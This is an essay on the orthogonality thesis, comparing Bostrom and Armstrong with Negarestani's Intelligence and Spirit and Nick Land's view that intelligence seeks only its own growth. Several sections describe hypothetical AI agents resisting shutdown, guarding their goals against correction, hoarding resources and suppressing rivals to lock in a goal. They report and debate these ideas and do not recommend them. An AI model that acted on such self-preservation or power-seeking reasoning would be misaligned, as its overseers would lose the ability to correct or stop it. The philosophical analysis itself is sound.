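# Negarestani's Intelligence and Spirit and the orthogonality thesis

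## The orthogonality thesis and how Bostrom and Armstrong defend it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The stock example is a machine far more capable than any human whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the thesis and led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, holds that such a machine is possible. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the same institute, defends a narrower version and argues that people able to build superintelligent machines would face few obstacles to building this one. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who wrote *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), disagrees. According to Urbanomic's *Artificial Will*, he thinks true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals and norms without end, so a machine that could only pursue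 paperclips would not qualify. Nick Land, also a philosopher, rejects the thesis on other grounds. In a blog post that Pollack (2017) quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land maintains that the only real purposes are those that serve almost any further aim, like self-preservation and acquiring resources. Negarestani's book never mentions Land, but Vincent Le, in a review, takes Land to be its main target.

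### Bostrom's thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. The paperclip machine has one final goal, but it will adopt many instrumental ones, such as getting steel and electricity and learning metallurgy. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with these two axes, every point stands for a logically possible agent. He also writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" can, in principle, go with "more or less any final goal". He says "more or less" because there are some minor constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for very complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent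 for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom does not suppose that it would be easy to give a machine the goal its designers want.

People tend to find the paperclip machine absurd, and Bostrom attributes this to the narrow range of minds they have encountered. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains have nearly identical architecture, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its one fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi, and Bostrom thinks such goals would be easier to build in than human values.

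Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might never give up such a goal for a better one. David Hume's theory of motivation supports him. Hume thought that beliefs move people to act only in combination with a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth about value, including that paperclips do not matter much, and remain unmoved. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. If Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate on their own, the machine might still have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its workings might also be so alien that they contain nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

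The more important reply depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is something close to instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". To distinguish this from richer notions of rationality, he borrows a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He will choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would, but this doesn't change how he plans for the next one. Parfit holds that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that. The man could still be superb at predicting events and arranging his affairs, and so highly intelligent in the sense the thesis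 requires, even if he fails to respond to some objective reason that a fully rational person would heed.

Bostrom then treats morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and fully comprehending them means being moved by them, the thesis can survive. A machine could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack whatever else is needed for full rationality or for comprehending the moral facts. To defeat the thesis, a critic would therefore have to show not only that devotion to paperclips is unreasonable, but also that a machine cannot plan superbly without the part of reason that detects the mistake. Bostrom chooses the thinner notion because anyone who wants to predict what powerful systems will do needs to know how well they plan, and a system that fails every test of moral or prudential rationality could still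 have an enormous effect on the world.

### Goal preservation

So far the argument shows at most that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist. It doesn't show whether such a machine would stay a paperclip-maker while it learned and rewrote its own software. On that question, Bostrom builds on the work of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These basic drives include improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and protecting their own goals. The drives are instrumental, so a chess-playing robot doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. It has a reason to resist because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests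 a psychological tug. He points out that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Goal preservation is the drive that matters most for the thesis. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. A malicious arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The agent refuses because its future self would then burn books, which is a terrible outcome by its present standard. Let *U* be the agent's present way of scoring outcomes and *V* the proposed replacement. The agent compares the *U*-score it can expect if it keeps *U* with the *U*-score it can expect if it switches to *V*. It does not consider how well outcomes would score under *V*. The reasoning holds for any agent that foresees how a change of goals would alter its conduct and judges the result by the goals it has when it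 chooses.

Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular body, as long as something keeps pursuing its final goals. An intelligent agent will, however, constantly revise its instrumental goals as it learns.

Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might openly adopt a taste for costly revenge to deter attack. It might adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it. It might delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost certainly never apply. Or it might already have the goal of becoming a different sort of agent, such as a more compassionate one. In each case the agent changes its goals because the change serves goals it already has.

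### Armstrong's narrower version

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong (2013) defended it at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly because the opposite view turned out to be surprisingly common. One opponent he names is the computer scientist András Kornai, who draws on Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978).

Gewirth begins with an agent that acts voluntarily for some purpose. The agent must regard that purpose as good, at least by its own definition. It cannot act without freedom and well-being, so it must count these as necessary goods and claim a right to them. It must then accept that other agents with purposes have the same right. Gewirth calls the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires an agent to act in accord with the rights of others to freedom and well-being as well as its own. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact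 of AGI*, wants to turn this argument into a formally verified proof. Kornai writes that if the argument can be shown to be free of error, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines that can reason well enough to understand it. Kornai also concedes that the penalty for ignoring such a proof is fairly mild, since agents live in contradiction with themselves all the time.

Armstrong takes his question to be mainly an empirical one about which motivations people could actually code into a machine. He does not try to refute Gewirth or settle whether moral facts exist, a dispute that philosophers have no agreed way of resolving. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the detonation because people will die, and the question is whether a much smarter bomb would behave differently. Like Bostrom, he uses a thin notion of intelligence, and he says that "efficiency" would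 be a better word for it.

Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis, "taken literally, is false." Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and so are incompatible with some levels of it. An agent that wants to be much less efficient could start out clever, but it would not remain so, and it is hard to see how it became clever in the first place. Other goals are too unwieldy for any agent to work with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check what it is. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and defends the narrower claim that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

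Armstrong claims that for each feasible goal there is a possible agent that is highly intelligent and has that goal. He does not claim that an agent's goals and intelligence vary freely as it develops, which he thinks would be hard even to define. The existence claim is hard to dispute. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), which criticises the broader doctrine, grants "entirely" that a genius paperclip-maker exists somewhere among the possible minds, and disputes only what realistic training and competition would produce. For machines that people could build, Armstrong makes a still weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. He says his arguments make this more likely but do not prove it.

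His case starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an idealised agent that collects as much reward as possible. Roughly, AIXI considers every computable account of its surroundings, gives simpler accounts more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Up to a finite constant, no other agent does better. The design doesn't fix what the reward is for. If someone can measure progress towards a goal, they can reward that progress, and AIXI will pursue the goal as well as it would any other.

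No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent some goal *G* and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would accomplish *G*. With its unlimited resources, the agent would produce the most effective design the laws of physics permit. The machine could exist even though its designer could not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal *G*, even this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motive to succeed would fail too, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent that pursues *G*. Denying the thesis further implies that a wealthy society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not do it, which seems to Armstrong to contradict everything we know about human nature.

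### From human-level machines to superintelligence

A machine that could exist may still be beyond what people can build, so Armstrong next considers machines of roughly human ability. The thesis clearly holds for designs in which the goal is a separate component, a utility function that assigns a score to each outcome, because programmers can replace that function without changing how the machine plans. Many designs have no such component, and neither do humans. For these, Armstrong relies on the variety of human motives. Saints, serial killers, accountants and conceptual artists have all had human-level intelligence, and a digital copy of any of them would have that person's goals. Developers could then push those goals further by rewarding increasingly extreme behaviour.

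Armstrong gets a much wider range of goals by considering instrumental ones. A person with a gun to their head will do almost anything, without becoming any less intelligent. He proposes to combine the threatened person and the gunman in a single machine. The part that plays the gunman can be quite stupid, because it only has to measure progress towards *G* and punish the rest of the system when progress stalls. The whole then behaves as a human-level agent with goal *G*. One could combine an employer and an employee in the same way, with an internal reward in place of a salary. A stronger version of the orthogonality thesis goes further and holds that an agent could value paperclips for their own sake without having any mental defect that a well-paid human paperclip-maker lacks.

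Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable for superintelligent machines. People would have to create these through some process, such as repeated self-improvement, which might not be able to produce machines with every goal. He distinguishes two versions of this objection. According to the incompleteness thesis, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence of human design could have. According to the convergence thesis, all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of motives found among people today. Incompleteness would be enough to refute orthogonality, but those who expect intelligent machines to turn out moral usually have convergence in mind. Armstrong suspects that convergence appeals to people because of the vocabulary, since it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality but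 ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would end up performing the same task.

Goal preservation now does its work. A builder with goal *G* will be less likely to achieve *G* if the finished machine wants something else, and so has every reason to prevent the change. The convergence thesis therefore has to assume all of the following, for the vast majority of goals *G*:

1. A superintelligence with goal *G* is possible.
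2. Some entity has goal *G* and is capable of building a superintelligence.
3. Any attempt by that entity to build a superintelligence with goal *G* will nevertheless fail, and the machine will converge on some other goal.
4. This happens even if the entity knows about the convergence and explicitly tries to avoid it.
5. An entity with goal *G* that raises its own intelligence step by step has no way of doing so that preserves *G*.

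Armstrong thinks his earlier arguments have established that such machines and such builders can exist. An opponent would then have to claim that every builder fails, however well prepared, which he finds very unlikely. He adds that even if builders kept missing the goals they aimed at, accidents and faulty engineering might just as easily widen the range of resulting goals as narrow it. He thinks the argument has less force against incompleteness, since some kinds of goal might be possible in theory but unreachable in practice.

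The oracle argument starts from a superintelligent system, called an oracle, that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about what would follow from a given decision. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level machine with goal *G*. The machine lists its possible actions, queries the oracle about the consequences of each, and takes the one that best accomplishes *G*. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal *G*, and *G* could be anything. So if the orthogonality thesis is false, oracles are impossible. Yet any superintelligence must itself be able to predict the consequences of its actions and pick the best. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that only agents with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

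Armstrong is less confident about his last method, since it may depend on how the machine is set up. The operators of a superintelligence that loves humanity promise it something wonderful tomorrow if it works towards *G* today. It does so, and at midnight they switch it off without keeping the promise. In the morning they start a fresh copy and make it the same promise. Each day's work is only the output of an algorithm that has received certain inputs. Anyone who thinks the scheme is impossible would have to believe that people can create an algorithm that behaves this way if it will keep running afterwards, but not if they are going to turn it off.

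## Negarestani's account of intelligence as the ability to revise one's own ends

Bostrom's critics have to show that an agent cannot plan superbly without also being able to find fault with its own goals. Negarestani (2018) argues this in *Intelligence and Spirit*. He holds that an agent needs concepts to think about whatever it encounters, that using concepts means answering to reasons, and that an agent that answers to reasons cannot exempt its own goals from them.

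Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and former systems engineer, approaches the mind by asking what it would take to build one. His project is an artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with at least the full range of human abilities to think and act. At the book's New York launch in November 2018, he discussed what the word "intelligence" should cover with Mackay, the book's editor, and distinguished three levels. The lowest is intelligent behaviour, such as finding a way through a maze, which is common in nature and which single-purpose algorithms can reproduce. The next is mind, the set of abilities that lets an agent make sense of the world. The highest is intelligence proper, which is what an agent does with a mind when it works out what to think and do. Bostrom's thinner sense of the word covers only part of this, since working out what to do includes working out which ends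 are worth having.

### Hegel, Sellars and Brandom

Negarestani takes from Hegel the idea that a mind belongs to a community. He uses Hegel's word *Geist*, usually translated "spirit" or "mind", for a community of agents who hold one another to norms. A norm is a standard by which a claim or an act can be correct or incorrect. In a long and sympathetic review, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, Moynihan (2019) explains this with the Hegel scholar Robert Pippin's remark that priests, knights and citizens are not natural kinds. A medical examination could not reveal that someone is a knight. A person becomes a knight when other people recognise certain rights and duties, and being a thinker is the same sort of status.

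Hegel also describes how such a community changes. An agent's view of itself gives it reasons to change, and the change leads it to a new view of itself. For example, a society that comes to regard all its members as free has a reason to abolish slavery, and afterwards it will understand freedom differently. Negarestani thinks Kant missed this because he treated the basic forms of human thought and experience as fixed.

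The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars contributes the distinction between reasons and causes. A blow to the head might cause a man to believe that it is Tuesday, but it would not justify the belief, even if it were Tuesday. Sellars's phrase "the space of reasons" refers to the practice in which people justify and challenge claims and acts, rather than explain what produced them. In a passage from p. 439 that Moynihan quotes, Negarestani says we should always try to explain thinking through physical processes. But it would be a mistake to suppose that we could learn from such an explanation what thoughts are as things governed by rules. Sapience, the ability to use concepts and respond to reasons, differs in this respect from merely sensing and reacting.

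Negarestani takes his account of concepts from Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas. Someone who says that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured, and cannot consistently add that it is green all over. Grasping the concept means knowing such things. Brandom often contrasts this with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may respond to red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't know what follows from what it has said or what would count against it. For Brandom, a commitment is a claim or plan that an agent can be asked to justify and that binds the agent to its consequences. In his conversation with Mackay, Negarestani makes the same point with "blue" and adds that each such judgement belongs to a web of others. He therefore doubts that any single specialised algorithm could do what a concept does.

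### The education of an automaton

The middle chapters of the book apply these ideas in a long thought experiment about a simple automaton. Negarestani calls this kind of construction a toy model in *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk that overlaps with the second chapter. A toy model is simple enough to take apart, and tinkering with it exposes hidden assumptions. The automaton is named Kanzi, after a bonobo that learned to communicate with symbols. Moynihan recounts that the bonobo asked for a stick and a marshmallow near a fire and made itself a dessert.

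At first Kanzi has only sensors, a memory and some means of acting. Its wiring links its inputs to its actions, and if its builders have given it a target, it pursues the target because of that wiring. Next it acquires a perspective on space and time. Here Negarestani adapts Kant's account of how the mind assembles experience. The mind gives impressions a place and an order, then carries earlier ones forward in memory so that they combine into a stable image, and finally recognises what kind of thing the image shows. He compares this to building a toy robot from Lego, where the concept of a robot determines which bricks belong together and how.

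Kanzi can do the earlier parts of this work before it has any concepts. The opening of the fifth chapter, which Urbanomic excerpted as *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, describes an automaton that can tell one item from another in space and time. These items are still only analogous to the objects of human thought, and are neither objective nor subjective. If we say that Kanzi sees a stick, we are using our own concept to describe an automaton that has no concepts. Negarestani thinks this is useful because it lets us ask what we would have to add to Kanzi to make the description literally true.

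His answer is other automata and a language that they share. To take an invented example, suppose that a white stick lies near the fire and Kanzi's sensors classify it as orange. As long as Kanzi is alone, it has no use for a distinction between how the stick seems and how it is. It might look again in daylight and respond differently, but nothing would make the later response a correction of the earlier one. Now suppose that a second automaton calls the stick white. Kanzi has to defend its claim or withdraw it, and one way to withdraw it is to say that the stick only seems orange. Sellars analysed talk of how things look along these lines. Someone who says that a tie looks green admits to being inclined to call it green, but stops short of claiming that it is. So an agent has to be able to make and retract claims before it can say how things merely seem.

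The book treats this exchange as a technical matter. Moynihan describes how the automata first turn a stream of sound into stable units (p. 319), and how symbols acquire relations to one another before they can represent anything in the world (pp. 303–304). The automata then play "games of refutations" (p. 297), in which each holds the others to account. According to *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book models their dialogue with ludics, the logician Jean-Yves Girard's theory in which meaning arises from moves and countermoves (pp. 365–376). Kanzi comes to have an objective world in view only through such exchanges. Negarestani therefore expects that a human-level artificial mind will need a system of many agents (p. 249).

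Even then Kanzi is a beginner. Negarestani borrows the acronym CHILD, for "Concept-Having Intelligence of Low Degree", from the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, and takes up Alan Turing's suggestion that one might educate a machine like a child. Negarestani's curriculum begins with words such as "must", "could" and "should" (pp. 282–284). Moynihan explains that these words come so early because a rule covers even cases that never arise. The rules of chess would forbid moving a rook diagonally even if nobody ever tried it, so a pupil who knew only what players had done would not yet know the rule.

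### Why prediction is not enough

The story of Kanzi would lose its point if a machine could become generally intelligent just by accumulating more of the skills it started with. In his talk, Negarestani calls this view "hard parochialism". Its supporters think that general intelligence differs only in quantity from the intelligent behaviours found throughout nature, so reproducing and combining enough of them will produce a mind.

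Le (2019), in *Spirit in the Crypt*, reports Negarestani's attack on the "flat" picture of mind behind this view (pp. 14–15). On this picture, everything a mind does is one sort of process, such as handling information, and there are no levels of organisation that need different kinds of explanation. Negarestani objects that we could then credit a rock or a piece of Swiss cheese with a mind, since physical processes go on in those too. He calls the idea of an unbounded superintelligence a "myth" that arises from failing to say what a thing must be able to do to count as intelligent. At the book's launch, he compared the problem to the hardness of a metal beam. Hardness means one thing at the scale of the whole beam and another at the scale of its crystals, so an engineer will want to know which scale a question concerns before answering it. Negarestani thinks questions about the mind need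 the same care.

According to Le, the appendix (pp. 523–544) more specifically targets Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, because they picture a superintelligence as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one that adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses perfectly as evidence comes in. Negarestani argues that induction, the drawing of general conclusions from observed regularities, cannot be enough for general intelligence. He starts from David Hume's point that past regularities do not guarantee future ones. Justifying induction by its past success would be circular, because that argument is itself inductive.

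Two later versions of the problem, by Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam, are harder to dismiss. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. To predict that later emeralds will be green rather than grue, a reasoner must already favour some concepts over others. Putnam's argument applies to any inductive method that a computer could carry out. If a program predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, one can build a string by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. That string follows a definite rule, yet the program gets every digit wrong. The unlimited predictor inside Hutter's AIXI avoids this problem only because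 no computer could run it.

Negarestani adds a doubt about memory, which he takes from Bertrand Russell. The universe could have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with our memories of an earlier past, so even the record from which induction starts rests on an assumption (pp. 526–527). Always preferring the simplest theory doesn't justify induction either, because a false theory may be simpler than the true one (p. 544). Negarestani uses these arguments against the idea that one method of inquiry could make up a whole mind. They don't show that people succeed where machines fail, since people cannot answer Hume either. People combine induction with other ways of inquiring, and Negarestani thinks that a model of general intelligence has to do so too (p. 535). Earlier in the book, he also argues that "prediction isn't explanation" (pp. 312–315). To explain something, an agent must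 select what matters and say why, which requires concepts.

### The argument about goals

If all this is right, a machine that matches human thinkers across the board has to be sapient. The argument that such a machine could not have a permanently fixed goal then takes five steps:

1. A generally intelligent agent uses concepts.
2. Using concepts requires norms, because there are correct and incorrect ways to apply a concept.
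3. Norms exist only within a practice whose members can challenge one another's commitments.
4. An agent's goals are practical commitments and belong to the same practice.
5. The goals of a generally intelligent agent are therefore open to challenge and revision, and none of them is fixed for good.

Some philosophers would reject the second step and say that reasoning is just information processing, or a disguise for power. Negarestani calls such a person a "greedy sceptic" (p. 152). But the sceptic presents this account as correct and gives reasons for it, and so relies on the norms that the account was supposed to explain away.

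Negarestani differs from Bostrom most in claiming that goals are commitments. Thirst can push an animal towards water without the animal having any view about whether to drink, but a goal that features in a plan has consequences and excludes alternatives, just as calling a ball red does. A machine that plans to make paperclips has to work out that it needs steel, and that it cannot also let a shipyard have all the steel. Its goal also has conceptual content, which leaves questions that the machine must settle as it learns, such as whether a clip too small to hold any paper counts as a paperclip. Wiring might cause the machine to answer one way or the other, but only reasons could make the answer correct. Once the machine can ask whether something is really a paperclip, it has the abilities it needs to ask why it should make paperclips at all.

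The book makes a similar point about popular stories of superintelligence. In a passage from pp. 107–108 that Le quotes, Negarestani observes that these stories assume machines capable of autonomy, the appraisal and revision of values, organised goal-seeking and self-enhancement. Each of these presupposes some form of self-knowledge, and so do the "negotiation, persuasion, or even threat and plotting" that make the machines frightening. The stories never explain where this self-knowledge comes from. Omohundro's book-loving agent, for example, has to represent its own goal, imagine having another, and judge between them before it can refuse to become a book-burner. On Negarestani's account, an agent that can do this is already giving itself reasons, so it can understand a demand for a reason to go on loving books.

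Negarestani states the conclusion most directly on p. 397, which Moynihan quotes. An artificial agent with at least the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", and this holds "even if it was originally wired to be a paperclip maximizer". He thus allows that builders could give a machine such a goal, and that a less capable machine might keep it, but he denies that the original wiring could determine the machine's goals once it had become sapient. At the launch he said that a narrow system can learn to make coffee that people enjoy, but asked why a general intelligence would want to make coffee to suit human taste.

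An earlier essay helps to explain how pursuing a goal could lead an agent to revise it. Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, argues that nobody can commit to something by sheer will, free of "ramifications and growing obligations". A commitment brings others with it, which the agent has to discover over time. A woman who agrees to look after a friend's dog may discover a week later that she has to pay a vet and cancel a holiday. The essay is about what commitment to humanity means, but the same reasoning would apply to a machine. To make paperclips well, a machine must care whether its beliefs about steel are true. That commits it to weighing evidence fairly and listening to critics who know more than it does, and some of those critics may question the goal of making paperclips. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, says that people who take up the project of self-determination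 begin to revise their picture of what they are. He thinks the best model for a being that follows its own rules in this way is a computer with logical autonomy.

Negarestani's discussion of time shows how deep this revision could go. In the talk, he cites the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that the one-way direction of time might be an illusion due to our limited viewpoint, much as "down" depends on where on the earth one stands. Whether or not Boltzmann was right, people could understand the suggestion and look for evidence, even though it contradicts one of the most basic features of their experience. If an intelligence can question its own sense of time, it would be strange for any of its goals to be beyond question.

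Revision in Negarestani's sense also differs from drifting among arbitrary goals. In Moynihan's reconstruction of the reasoning on p. 399, an agent must judge between claims to be objective, and it must measure them against some good to judge them. Wherever there is a good there is also a better, so an intelligent agent is always trying to improve on something, including itself. Negarestani connects this with Plato's idea of the Good. On p. 469 he says that intelligence acts *from* inexhaustible ends rather than *towards* them. For example, someone who cares about truth holds everything they say to that standard, so they never finish with it as they would finish building a shed.

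A machine that maximises paperclips would never finish either, but Moynihan thinks it falls short of intelligence. It measures success only by how much of something exists, and no quantity of a thing is evidence that it was worth making. He concludes that fears of superintelligences that are "quantitative giants, yet axiological dwarfs" (immensely capable machines with stunted values) are "likely overwrought". This is more cautious than the flat denial on p. 397.

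### Whether the book is a reply to the orthogonality thesis

None of Negarestani's chapter or section headings mentions the orthogonality thesis, but some of his commentators present the book as opposing it. Moynihan calls the fear of misguided superintelligences "orthogonalist angst". The *Artificial Will* chapter from Urbanomic contrasts an "orthogonalist" school around Bostrom and Yudkowsky with a "neo-rationalist" one that includes Negarestani. The overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, says that he does not engage with arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue the goals we want. It is still fair to read the book as opposing the thesis, because Negarestani mentions the paperclip maximiser by name on pp. 104 and 397, and in the second passage he denies what Bostrom's thesis implies about it.

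*Artificial Will* also points out how much the two sides share. Both accept that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, so neither thinks that facts about intelligence could yield the ends an intelligent agent should have. Negarestani therefore denies that any drive is essential to intelligence, and leaves its ends to agents who can ask one another for reasons.

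## Land's claim that intelligence has a goal of its own, and Negarestani's answer

Land thinks intelligence supplies a goal of its own, which is more intelligence. Bostrom and Negarestani agree that it does not.

Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013) describes Land as the key figure in recent debates about accelerationism, a term the theorist Benjamin Noys coined for thinkers who wanted to break through the limits of capitalism by turning capitalism against itself. In Land's version, capitalism and artificial intelligence are essentially the same process, and people should speed it up even though it will leave them behind. Negarestani was once close to Land. O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* counts him among the accelerationists Land inspired, and according to Le, Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence.

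### From drives to ends

Land starts from the basic drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Omohundro and Bostrom treat as instrumental goals. In his post "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack reproduces in part in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land maintains that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that every final goal found in nature began as an instrumental one and became an end only through "hypertrophy", or overgrowth. For example, a taste for sweetness once led our ancestors to ripe fruit and the energy in it, but people now enjoy sweetness for its own sake, even in diet lemonade, which contains no energy.

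Pollack finds this history plausible but doesn't think it should make anyone prefer intelligence to the human concerns that Land calls "monkey business". He argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals, and he might choose to love his neighbour.

The history would not help Land even if it were right in every case, because a means that has become an end is an end. Someone who drinks diet lemonade for the taste wants the taste, whatever sweetness did for their ancestors. Evolution favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and it produced creatures that want lemonade, revenge and good conversation. We would expect this sort of variety if Bostrom's thesis is true. To call only the original drives real, Land needs some reason to think that the other ends won't last.

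### Self-improvement and competition

His reason is that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete one that doesn't. For illustration, suppose two equally capable machines can each double their capability every year by putting all their resources into improving themselves. The first has intelligence as its only goal, so it does this. The second uses a tenth of its resources to make paperclips, so its capability grows by a factor of 2^0.9 each year instead of 2. After ten years the first machine is 1,024 times as capable as it was at the start, and the second only 512 times. After fifty years the first is 32 times as capable as the second.

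But the paperclip machine doesn't have to use any resources on paperclips yet. If a rival might crush it, making paperclips now is a poor way to maximise them. It will reinvest everything for as long as the contest lasts, just as its rival does, so neither's final goal will give it an advantage.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay that restates Land's argument, anticipates this reply. It grants that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. It claims that, among agents that have to compete and improve themselves in complicated surroundings, those whose goals are tied to intelligence have a systematic advantage. The paperclip machine could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but its goal would still put it at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what in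 its new picture of the world corresponded to a piece of bent wire. It would also have to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wanted only more capability would not have to do either.

Having to translate its goal seems to be a small disadvantage for a machine, since it can store the goal and leave most of the translating until the contest is over. Its rival has a similar problem, because "intelligence" is at least as hard to define as "paperclip", and a machine whose goal is more intelligence will have to decide what counts as more each time its picture of the world changes. Turning down useful changes is a more serious disadvantage, because it affects the machine during the contest. How serious it is depends on how often a change that helps a machine compete would also damage its goal, which the author does not estimate.

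The author also appeals to human history. An urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Since human goals have broadened so much, the author sees little reason to expect a far more capable mind to keep a goal as rigid as a bacterium's. This history is some evidence that goals broaden as minds become more capable, but weaker evidence that they all broaden in the same direction. For example, the author mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, and few of them do so to become more intelligent.

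The author treats the possibility of lock-in as the central question. A machine with a stupid goal might need to win only once, because it could then suppress every rival whose competition would put it at a disadvantage for having that goal. The author answers that keeping such a position would be an enormous intellectual task, since the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. The machine would therefore have a reason to stay intelligent, but this doesn't give it a reason to abandon a goal such as making paperclips.

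One commenter on the essay doubted that competition favours intelligence, arguing that ants do extremely well without much of it and that huge numbers of simple programs that replicate easily and copy useful tricks from one another might beat a few brilliant machines. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. People have tried roughly this on bacteria with antibiotics, but resistant strains keep evolving. The author lists findings that would count against the essay, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes, and narrow-minded agents that routinely beat those that optimise for intelligence.

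Even if the argument from competition succeeded, it would not refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible. It would support something close to the convergence thesis that Armstrong attacked, with more intelligence as the only goal left at the end. Armstrong's main objection was to ask how every builder who wanted a machine with goal *G* could fail to get one. That objection does not apply to this version, because on Land's account a builder might succeed, and the machine might keep pursuing *G* until a rival destroyed it.

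### Gandhi's pill

Land also has an argument about what an intelligent agent ought to choose. In a story often used in discussions of goal preservation, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In a post on what he calls the will to think, Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, even radically. Gandhi can't anticipate how they would change, because only someone who has taken the pill can think the change through. The will to think is the desire to take this pill. Land says the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence to tell us what is right. He believes that any answer except "no" is self-contradictory and that, historically, nobody can sustain it.

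One of Land's readers objected that Gandhi has more than two options. Gandhi could look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values. He could also start by working out what it would mean for a change of values to be a mistake, or which ways of thinking tend to get philosophical questions right. A defender of Land might answer that thinking hard about such questions will change Gandhi's values even without the pill. Perhaps it will, but some people think about the foundations of ethics and conclude that they should keep their values.

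The story also doesn't distinguish between two ways Gandhi's values might change. The pill might let him see that some of them rest on a mistake, or it might change them as a side effect, as a head injury can change someone's character. Refusing the pill shows distrust of intelligence only if Gandhi knows that the change would come from better thinking. Land stipulates that Gandhi can't know this in advance, so a man who cares about other people's lives has good reason to hesitate. Land's remark that nobody can keep up a refusal repeats the argument from competition, since he expects that those who refuse the pill will lose to those who take it. That argument doesn't depend on the story.

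### Pythia and the oxygen reply

Land uses the name Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi, for a superintelligence that pursues only its own growth. He argues that if we need Pythia to get any of the things we could consistently want, then Pythia is "what we really want". Curing cancer takes intelligence, and so does making paperclips. Le quotes a more general version of the argument from *Crypto-Current*, Land's book about bitcoin, which he serialised on his blog: "To will the end—whatever the end—is to will the means, automatically". Since intelligence is a means to every end, Land takes it to be the end behind all the others.

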